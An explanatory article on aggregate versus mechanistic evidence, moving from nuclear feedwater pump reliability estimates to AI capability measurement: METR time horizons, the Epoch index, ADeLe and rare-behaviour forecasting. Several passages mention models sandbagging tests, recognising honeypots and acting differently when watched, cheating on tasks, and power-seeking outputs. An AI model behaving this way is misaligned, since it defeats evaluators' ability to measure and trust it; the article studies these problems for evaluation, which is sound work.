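# Aggregate and mechanistic evidence in estimates of AI capability and risk

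## What are aggregate and mechanistic evidence?

Aggregate evidence about a system comes from its overall output or behaviour, without reference to how the system produces it. Mechanistic evidence comes from the system's parts and how they interact, and an analyst uses it to work out the overall result. The two are also called top-down and bottom-up evidence.

People who estimate what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or how much harm it could cause, use both aggregate and mechanistic evidence. A developer can give a language model a thousand programming problems and count how many it solves. Researchers can also test the separate skills that programming needs, or examine the computations inside the model, and use what they find to predict what it will do. The two kinds of evidence sometimes lead to different answers, and somebody has to decide which to believe. Engineers had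 this problem long before AI researchers did, and a set of emergency pumps is a good first example.

### A pump system, estimated twice

A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. In a pressurised water reactor, if the main water supply to the steam generators stops, the auxiliary feedwater system pumps water to them to carry that heat away. Most designs have two to four "trains", each a pump with its own driver and valves, and one working train is usually enough. *Auxiliary/Emergency Feedwater System Reliability, 1987–1995* (Poloski, Grant and colleagues, 1998) uses incident reports from 72 American reactors to estimate how often the system fails when a plant needs it.

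One way to do this is to count failures. The reports recorded 1,117 unplanned demands on the system, and the whole system did not fail in any of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero, so Poloski and colleagues made a simple Bayesian estimate of 0.00045 failures per demand, or about 1 in 2,200. (Assuming half a failure in 1,118 demands, a standard convention for counts this low, gives the same number.) The 90% uncertainty interval is very wide, from about 1 in 560,000 to 1 in 590.

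The other way starts from the components, which failed 78 times in those same 1,117 demands. Pumps did not start or stopped after starting, or the valves that control the flow did not work. Poloski and colleagues estimated a probability for each kind of fault and combined them in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down to the faults that could cause it. Averaged over the 72 plants, the resulting estimate was 0.000034 per demand, about 1 in 29,000.

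That is thirteen times lower than the estimate from the count. The two are still compatible, because the lower figure lies well inside the interval around the higher one. But the agreement is weak, because the interval spans a factor of nearly a thousand and both estimates rest on the same nine years of reports, so they share any errors in those reports.

A fault tree requires information about how component failures affect the system, as well as how often they occur. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, its chance of failure is 1 in a million. If either amplifier's failure causes the system to fail, the chance is 2 in 1,000. If a tenth of each amplifier's failures would take down the whole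 system, as a short circuit might, the chance of system failure from single failures alone is 1 in 5,000. The amplifiers' failure rate is the same in all three cases, but the results differ by a factor of up to 2,000.

The assumption that parts fail independently is the one that is most often wrong. In the pump study, common-cause failures (several parts failing at once from one shared cause) made up 72% to 99% of the estimated failure probability for designs with three or more trains of mixed type. Adding a fourth train to such a design made no significant difference.

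### What each kind of evidence is good for

An advantage of counting failures is that nobody has to know what causes them. If all the pumps stop for a reason no engineer imagined, the count still goes up by one. A fault tree includes only the faults somebody put into it, and Vesely and colleagues say these are the ones the analyst finds most credible. They call results like 10⁻¹⁶ absurd. When a fault tree gives a result that small, the system will fail at a much higher rate, in some way the analyst did not consider.

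Loss of the water source is an example of a missing part. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Auxiliary Feedwater Executive Summary*, plant risk studies usually discount this event or leave it out. It happened once in the 1,117 demands. A plant had isolated its main storage tank because of a leak, and the broken level recorder on the alternative tank showed 95% when the tank was about 65% full. The pumps automatically switched to the backup supply, which was fouled with clams and sludge, and the clams clogged the valves to two of the four steam generators. Enough water got through that the system as a whole did not fail, but an analyst is unlikely to have included this sequence of events in the tree beforehand.

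The omission affects the estimates. Safety studies usually assume that the pumps must run for 24 hours, much longer than most real demands lasted. For such a run, the fault trees of Poloski and colleagues give a failure probability of about 1 in 2,900 with failure data from the plants' own risk studies, and about 1 in 480, six times higher, with data from the incident reports. The water source is one of two main reasons for the gap. The other is a higher rate of steam-turbine pumps stopping mid-run. That rate is based on rather little data, so the higher estimate is not necessarily the better one.

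Counting also takes judgement. In one of the 1,117 demands, an operator deliberately disabled all three trains, without permission from the control room supervisor, to limit the normal cooling after a shutdown. Poloski and colleagues did not count this as a system failure because the plant had not lost its main feedwater. If they had, the count would have been one instead of zero, and the estimate based on it would have roughly tripled.

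The bigger weakness of a count is that it extrapolates only while conditions stay similar. The demands in the reports mostly followed routine shutdowns and lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Under those conditions, the count ranks designs that rely entirely on steam-turbine pumps as the least reliable. In a station blackout, when the plant loses its alternating current, these designs would do better than those with several electric pumps, because steam drives their pumps. Anyone who knows how the pumps work can predict this, but it can't be inferred from a table of past successes and failures.

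Very rare events raise the same difficulty, since there may be almost nothing to count. Idaho National Laboratory's *System Study*, a later evaluation of the same pumps at 69 reactors from 1998 to 2020, again feeds component data through a model of each plant. A first attempt at anything has no record to check a calculated number against, which makes the number easy to set aside. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recount that early in the Apollo programme a risk calculation "of some sort" gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

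### Three meanings of "parts"

Engineers can point to the parts of a pump system, but in AI the word "parts" can mean three different things, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

A mechanism can be the computations inside a network. Modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. The model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what those operations do. One part of the mechanism might be a group of operations that detects whether a text is in French. Interpretability is the study of such computations and what they represent. Someone who has the weights can read the exact value of each one without knowing what most of them are for.

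It can also mean the skills that a task needs, or the steps on the way to a harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls tests of this kind bottleneck assessments in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Experts name an ability that they think an attacker must gain to cause serious harm, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and testers check whether the model supplies it. The aggregate counterpart is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for a long stretch of the process, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. A bottleneck test is cheaper, but it depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. It can also miss an attacker who combines two models, each with the skill that the other lacks.

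Finally, it can mean the inputs to AI progress: compute (the amount of calculation used to train and run models), better algorithms, and the labour of researchers. Here the whole is the pace at which the field advances, rather than a model. A forecaster can either extend the trend in overall results or estimate how fast each input grows and how much it contributes.

Understanding one kind of part does not mean understanding another. We could understand every computation in today's best model and still be unable to predict next year's supply of chips, and we could list the steps in a cyberattack without learning anything about a network's weights. From here on, we therefore specify whether "parts" means computations, skills and steps, or inputs.

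What counts as the whole also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a submarine, which is both one element of a flotilla and a system with its own propulsion and navigation. Similarly, the failure rate of a reactor's feedwater pumps is an aggregate figure for the people who maintain them, but one input for someone estimating the risk of a reactor accident. A model's score on virology questions is aggregate evidence about its knowledge of virology, but it is evidence about only one part of whether the model would help a novice build a weapon.

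### What a test of an AI model measures

Much of the aggregate evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, standardised tests whose results researchers can compare across models and over time. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers also combine scores from many benchmarks into a single capability index, or express performance as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

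A benchmark score always depends on the test setup as well as the model. The description of a test in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompting technique, the configuration settings, the tools available to the model and the limit on how much text it may process. Elicitation means choosing these, and training the model further if necessary, to get the best performance it can give.

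Better tools and working procedures can greatly raise a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but a low score can understate a newer model's capability for the same reason.

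Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. A success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. Developers still draw reassurance from failures. In the practice the Frontier Model Forum describes, they match the effort of a realistic attacker, use versions of the model that refuse fewer requests, and leave a margin for later improvements in technique. If the model still lacks a necessary skill, they treat the risk as low.

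For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, since testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they doubt that current testing achieves this. For a model acting on its own, they reject the argument outright, because the model might use abilities that no tester found. This distinction seems right, because people can only misuse the abilities they manage to draw out, and there is no obvious reason why the model itself should be limited in the same way.

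What a model would do on its own also depends on its propensities, which are what it tends to do when it has a choice, as distinct from its capabilities, which are what it can do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. Testers sometimes probe propensity with a "honeypot", a situation in which the model could do harm apparently unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart point out that although a honeypot can expose bad behaviour, it cannot establish that a model will behave well elsewhere, because a model that recognises the test may act differently outside it.

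Propensity can also distort measurements of capability. A model that tends to hide its abilities may fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and so score too low. Pumps do not fail tests on purpose. The closest parallel in the feedwater reports is 5 of the 78 faults, all design problems, which appeared in real demands because plants ran the system differently then than in their normal tests.

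### Two similar distinctions

Forecasters distinguish an inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand, from an outside view, which starts from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases and how they turned out. Someone planning a new kitchen can add up the days for plumbing and tiling, or ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Here the inside view is mechanistic and the outside view is aggregate, which is often but not always so. Many of the probabilities in the pump study's fault trees are outside views of a part, since they come from how often similar pumps failed to start across many plants. A single plant's running record is aggregate evidence, even though it concerns only the case at hand.

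With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets the tester inspect and change the weights. Studying a network's computations directly requires white-box access, but testing its skills one at a time requires only black-box access. White-box access is also useful for collecting aggregate evidence. For example, testers can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then count how many tasks it completes.

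## What can overall performance tell us about an AI system?

The simplest aggregate measure of an AI model is the percentage of test tasks it completes. That percentage depends on both how hard the tasks are and how good the model is, and it stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to 100%. Researchers therefore try to measure the difficulty of the tasks too. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. The research institute Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of the many models that have taken it.

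### Tasks measured in human time

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR first works out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. In a technical note from March 2026, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks in about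 80 families of similar tasks, so there are fewer independent tests than tasks.

The model then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and METR chooses h and β to make the curve fit the model's results as closely as possible. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 16 hours and β = 1, the formula gives a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore four hours.

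A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model succeeds about half the time on average across tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours.

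The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found faster growth since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days. METR's newest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand figures from a press report, which puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

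### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not need human times. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch knows only the scores, so it searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores at once.

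This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose every slope is 1, and models A and B score 27% and 88% on an easy benchmark. The formula places A one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and B two units above it, so B is three units ahead of A. On a hard benchmark that A was never tested on, B scores 12% and a newer model, C, scores 50%. That puts C two units ahead of B, and therefore five ahead of A. With about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, these chains of comparisons are much longer, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

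The numbers on the scale are a convention. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving the slopes. GPT-5 scored 2.7 in Epoch's first version and scores 150 in the current one. GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on Epoch AI's September 2026 page about the model, but this does not mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

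### Why one graph is straight and the other curves upwards

Lewis argues that the index and the time horizon show essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and the formulas support this. The index rises in roughly a straight line over time, which looks like steady progress, while the time horizon rises exponentially, which looks like an explosion. METR's formula has ln h where Epoch's has C. If ability in this sense rises by a constant amount each year, so does the index, but h, measured in hours, is multiplied by a constant factor each year.

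Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that Epoch estimates the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's January figure. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the two measures on models METR had tested. It does show that someone who finds one graph alarming and the other reassuring is reacting to the choice of axis rather than to a difference in the rate of progress.

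To decide which axis is right, we would need a unit of capability that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Hours don't seem to be such a unit. Lewis points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single release would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

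The spacing between models in index points depends on the assumption that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, describes every benchmark. Lewis notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the scores about as well, and other curves would space the models differently but hardly change their order. So the index can rank models fairly reliably, but calling one model "twice as capable" as another has no clear meaning.

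Claims about acceleration are even less certain. Both measures show faster progress from about 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain some of this. Many new benchmarks from that period tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones. METR's suite also switches from a collection of short tasks to one of longer tasks at about the point where its trend steepens. He calls this explanation far from conclusive, but it weakens the case that the two measures confirm each other. Similar doubts apply to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses a capability index to judge how much AI is speeding up its own development.

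### Where the measurements give out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it used until November 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in that suite, so METR's estimate of about 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

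Because there are so few long tasks, how a handful of runs are scored can largely determine the result. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. No scoring choice is obviously correct. Scoring a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, and scoring it as a success treats it as able to, but the run is poor evidence for either conclusion.

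A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. Lewis reports that if you change all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%. This happens because one slope has to fit the whole range of tasks. Those failures flatten the curve, and without them it becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because if every task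 really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length could distort the doubling time. This could happen if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

The larger uncertainty is which tasks the horizon applies to. METR's suite consists mostly of self-contained technical problems that software can score. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are unrealistic and that METR's human testers are a small, biased sample. METR has itself listed many ways its tasks differ from real work, such as the absence of other agents to cooperate or compete with. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving, and found similar exponential trends but different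 horizons.

The November update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Internal figures from AI companies also suggest that the benchmark horizon overstates performance on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate was 35%. Both rates are below half, even though the tasks are far shorter than a working week. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that estimates derived from capability indices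 are 33 times too long.

Part of that gap is unsurprising, since a company's own researchers know their code and work faster than METR's newcomers. Researchers may also give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in the comparison over time. Naam is right that a horizon of a week on METR's tasks does not show that an agent can take over a week of a researcher's work, but his title goes too far if it means that METR measured those tasks wrongly.

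### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. But safety often depends on behavior that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and a test may contain no examples of it.

If a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

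For the 1,117 pump demands without a system failure, the bound is about 1 in 370. (The Bayesian interval stopped at 1 in 590 because it starts from an assumption that favours low rates.) For an AI model with 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so it could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in a million, and they would have to start again after any change to the model that might affect the failure rate.

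Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it will lead to the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it does. A query that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look harmless if a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability is still higher than that of a query that does so once in a billion attempts. Estimating these probabilities therefore gives testers information about failures before any have happened.

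Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest probabilities in the test are distributed. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ increases. They fit a line to the highest scores and extend it. In a deployment with n queries, the worst one should lie near the score that only 1 in n queries exceeds, so −ln p for that query shrinks as a power of n.

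An invented example shows how quickly the worst query's chance of producing the behaviour can rise as the number of queries grows. Suppose that chance, p, is one in a million among 1,000 test queries, and that −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in queries. The chance would then be 1 in 1,000 among 10,000 queries, about 1 in 32 among 100,000, and about 1 in 6 among a million. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

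Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking power-seeking actions. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had used to make them. Most forecasts of the probability that the worst query would produce the behaviour were within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is accurate enough to be useful when a direct count would find no cases.

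The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works violates this, and so does a new group of users with different interests. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold if it can recognise a test. Finally, somebody has to specify the behaviour in advance. A count of incidents picks up failures nobody imagined, but an elicitation probability can only be estimated for a failure that someone thought to look for. (Some researchers try to calculate the probability of rare outputs from a network's weights instead of sampling.)

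### Lower and upper bounds on capability

As Barnett and Thiergart argue, a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, even if the model later fails, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. However, a model that passes a test by cheating, or because it saw the answer during training, has not demonstrated the ability the test was meant to measure.

A model with a low success rate may still pose a risk. If it has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, somebody who can make 100 attempts and recognise a good result has a 99% chance of getting at least one. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of its two-hour tasks, and retrying is unlikely to help much with tasks like those. Testers should therefore report how failures are spread across tasks as well as the average.

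An upper bound on a model's ability requires an argument about the test as well as a result. Testers should match a realistic attacker's effort, including by training the model further if the attacker could, and it helps if they can show that performance stopped improving as they added effort. The tasks should also be no harder than the real ones, because failing a harder task is weak evidence that the model would fail an easier one. If the model cannot do a simplified version with every advantage, testers can reasonably infer that it cannot do the full version. They also need some reason to think the model was trying. One check is to train it on correct solutions, since a large improvement after a little training suggests that it already had the ability.

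An upper bound of this kind applies to a model together with the tools and techniques available at the time, so it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. When better tools appear, the developer can test the model again, but it can restrict access only if it has kept the weights private.

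## How well do component skills and steps predict the whole?

Testers can't run some tasks from end to end because a full test would take months or be dangerous. They can still measure a model on the skills and steps that such a task needs, and use the results to calculate how likely the model is to complete the whole task. These skills and steps are parts of the task, rather than computations inside the model.

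Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the attempt, the model completes the task 0.95²⁰ of the time, or 36%. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Small differences in per-step accuracy therefore matter a lot, and they are hard to measure. By the same calculation, a tester who tries one step 20 times will see no failures 36% of the time if the true success rate is 95%, and 82% of the time if it is 99%, so 20 trials without a failure do little to tell the two apart.

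### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Real attempts rarely end at the first mistake. Suppose a model succeeds at each step of a 20-step task 95% of the time and can retry each failed step once. If the second try is independent of the first, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 36% to 95%. This assumes that the model notices every failure, and if it notices only half, the overall rate is 59%. Checking its own work can therefore matter more than skill at any particular step. A test that scores steps one at a time won't measure this ability, because the model doesn't have to notice its own mistakes.

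Retries help less if the model fails for the same reason each time, as GPT-5 seemed to on the two-hour tasks it never completed. Success can also be correlated across steps. Suppose the model gets 99% of steps right on the half of tasks that suit it, and 91% on the other half. Its average per step is still 95%, but it now completes 48% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Correlation makes it more likely that all the steps succeed together, just as common causes made it more likely that all the pumps would fail together. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so someone who wrongly assumes the steps are independent will usually underestimate the risk.

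Some kinds of dependence work in the other direction. An attacker may complete one step so clumsily that the defenders notice and the next step becomes harder. In a software project, a mistake in step 3 may go unnoticed until step 12. Tests that start each step from a clean, prepared position miss these effects. In an early 2025 call for new benchmarks, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considered tests of separate subtasks useful for telling weak models apart, but wanted high scores to require a model to identify the subtasks and chain them together without supervision.

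### Why the hardest step matters most

In a hypothetical task with five necessary steps, a person completes the steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The product is 0.066, so the person succeeds about once in 15 attempts. If an AI model makes one of the easy steps certain, the overall chance rises by 11%, to 0.073. If the model instead raises the hard step from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance doubles, to 0.131. Making all four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance by only 52%, to 0.1.

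An average of the five scores does not show this. It rises from 74% to 76% after either improvement, because each adds ten percentage points to one step.

The same arithmetic shows that the hard step is the one most worth measuring. If we know only that its probability is between 0.02 and 0.5, the overall chance could be anywhere from 1.3% to 33%, and measuring the easy steps more carefully won't narrow that range much. This is the argument for the Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessments.

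An assessment that tests only the bottleneck step works only if there is no way around that step. If two independent routes past it each have a 10% chance of success, someone who can try both has a 19% chance of getting past it (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1). A new model might also open a third route that the calculation left out. Once AI makes the hard step easy, another step becomes the bottleneck, so an assessment that was right about last year's model can test the wrong skill this year.

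### Matching abilities to demands

Some tasks require several abilities at once rather than a sequence of steps. Answering a single question may require logic, knowledge of chemistry and careful reading. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that uses the same scales to rate the abilities a question requires and the abilities a model has. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

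ADeLe rates questions on 18 scales: 11 for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, 5 for branches of knowledge, and 2 for how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to "5 or more". A classic psychology puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved without her knowledge may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale and had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

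They then gave the questions to 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plotted its success rate against the demand level on that scale, using only questions whose demands on the other scales were no higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This is the same idea as METR's time horizon, but with 18 scales instead of one.

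Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example that shows what the profile adds. They imagine a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the model falls two levels short on the second ability. From the averages alone, we would predict success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

Zhou and colleagues made their forecasts by training a random forest (a statistical method that combines many decision trees) for each AI model, rather than by applying this rule directly. Each forest predicted success from a question's 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a question the AI model got right had received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

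On new questions from familiar tasks, ADeLe's forecasts scored 0.84 on average. On tasks that Zhou and colleagues left out of the training data, ADeLe's forecasts scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for a language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts and 0.74 for a method that used word statistics. On whole benchmarks left out of training, ADeLe's score fell to 0.75, but the other two methods scored much lower.

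A model's average score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here by definition, so the result is less bad than it sounds. If a model gets 71% of questions right, the average gives every question a 71% chance, which doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones. This is a real weakness for anyone who needs to know which questions the model will fail, but even a crude method, such as a separate average for each type of task, would do better on familiar tasks. The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison. ADeLe's AUROC is only 0.02 higher on new tasks, although ADeLe also explains each forecast, and its forecast probabilities were closer to the actual success rates.

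Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that is for new questions from familiar tasks. On new tasks, the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of forecasts were right.

In a 2026 summary, the ADeLe Team criticises the two popular single measures of AI progress. A time horizon uses only one dimension, much like ADeLe's scale for the amount of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has only one, and a model's place on it depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. The team also points out that researchers who estimated the number of underlying abilities in language models from data found one, two or three, depending on the study. These criticisms are fair if the aim is to predict success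 on a particular task, but they matter less for ranking models or following a trend, since models that are better at one thing are mostly better at others.

ADeLe has two gaps that matter for risk. Few of its questions were very hard, and its forecasts on new benchmarks lost more AUROC for models trained to reason at length (between 0.05 and 0.11) than for other models. The first version also predates today's agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. Zhou and colleagues recognise that long tasks are harder for a reason unrelated to any one ability. An exercise of ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten are right is harder than one addition, but demands no more mathematics. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would get all ten right about 60% of the time. The scale for amount of work captures some of this, but it doesn't measure whether the model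 can notice and repair a mistake.

### From attack steps to expected harm

A model's ability to complete a task is only part of the risk that somebody will use it to cause harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to calculate the rest. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, and each multiplies four factors:

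expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of causing $200,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 20%, the expected harm would more than double (1.2⁴ is 2.07), even though no single increase would look alarming.

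The chance of success is itself a product over the steps of the attack:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance that an attacker completes step 2 once they have completed step 1. Because the probabilities are conditional, the steps don't have to be independent. Strictly, each step should be conditional on all the earlier ones, but conditioning on only the previous step is exact if an attacker can't reach a step without completing all those before it. When an attacker can complete a step in more than one way, Murray and colleagues combine the alternatives with the formula for two routes past a bottleneck.

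They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using incident data, and an expert reviewed the estimates. No data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of completing a step, so they asked experts to estimate how AI would change each factor. For an attack on small companies, they chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two cybersecurity benchmarks. They then asked what each factor's value would be if attackers had a model that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.

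Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A full set of answers was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their disagreements and answered again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. To save effort, Murray and colleagues left out factors that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI. This is reasonable because making such a step certain can raise the total by at most 18%.

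Some of the answers were not sensible. One expert apparently overlooked the value without AI and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

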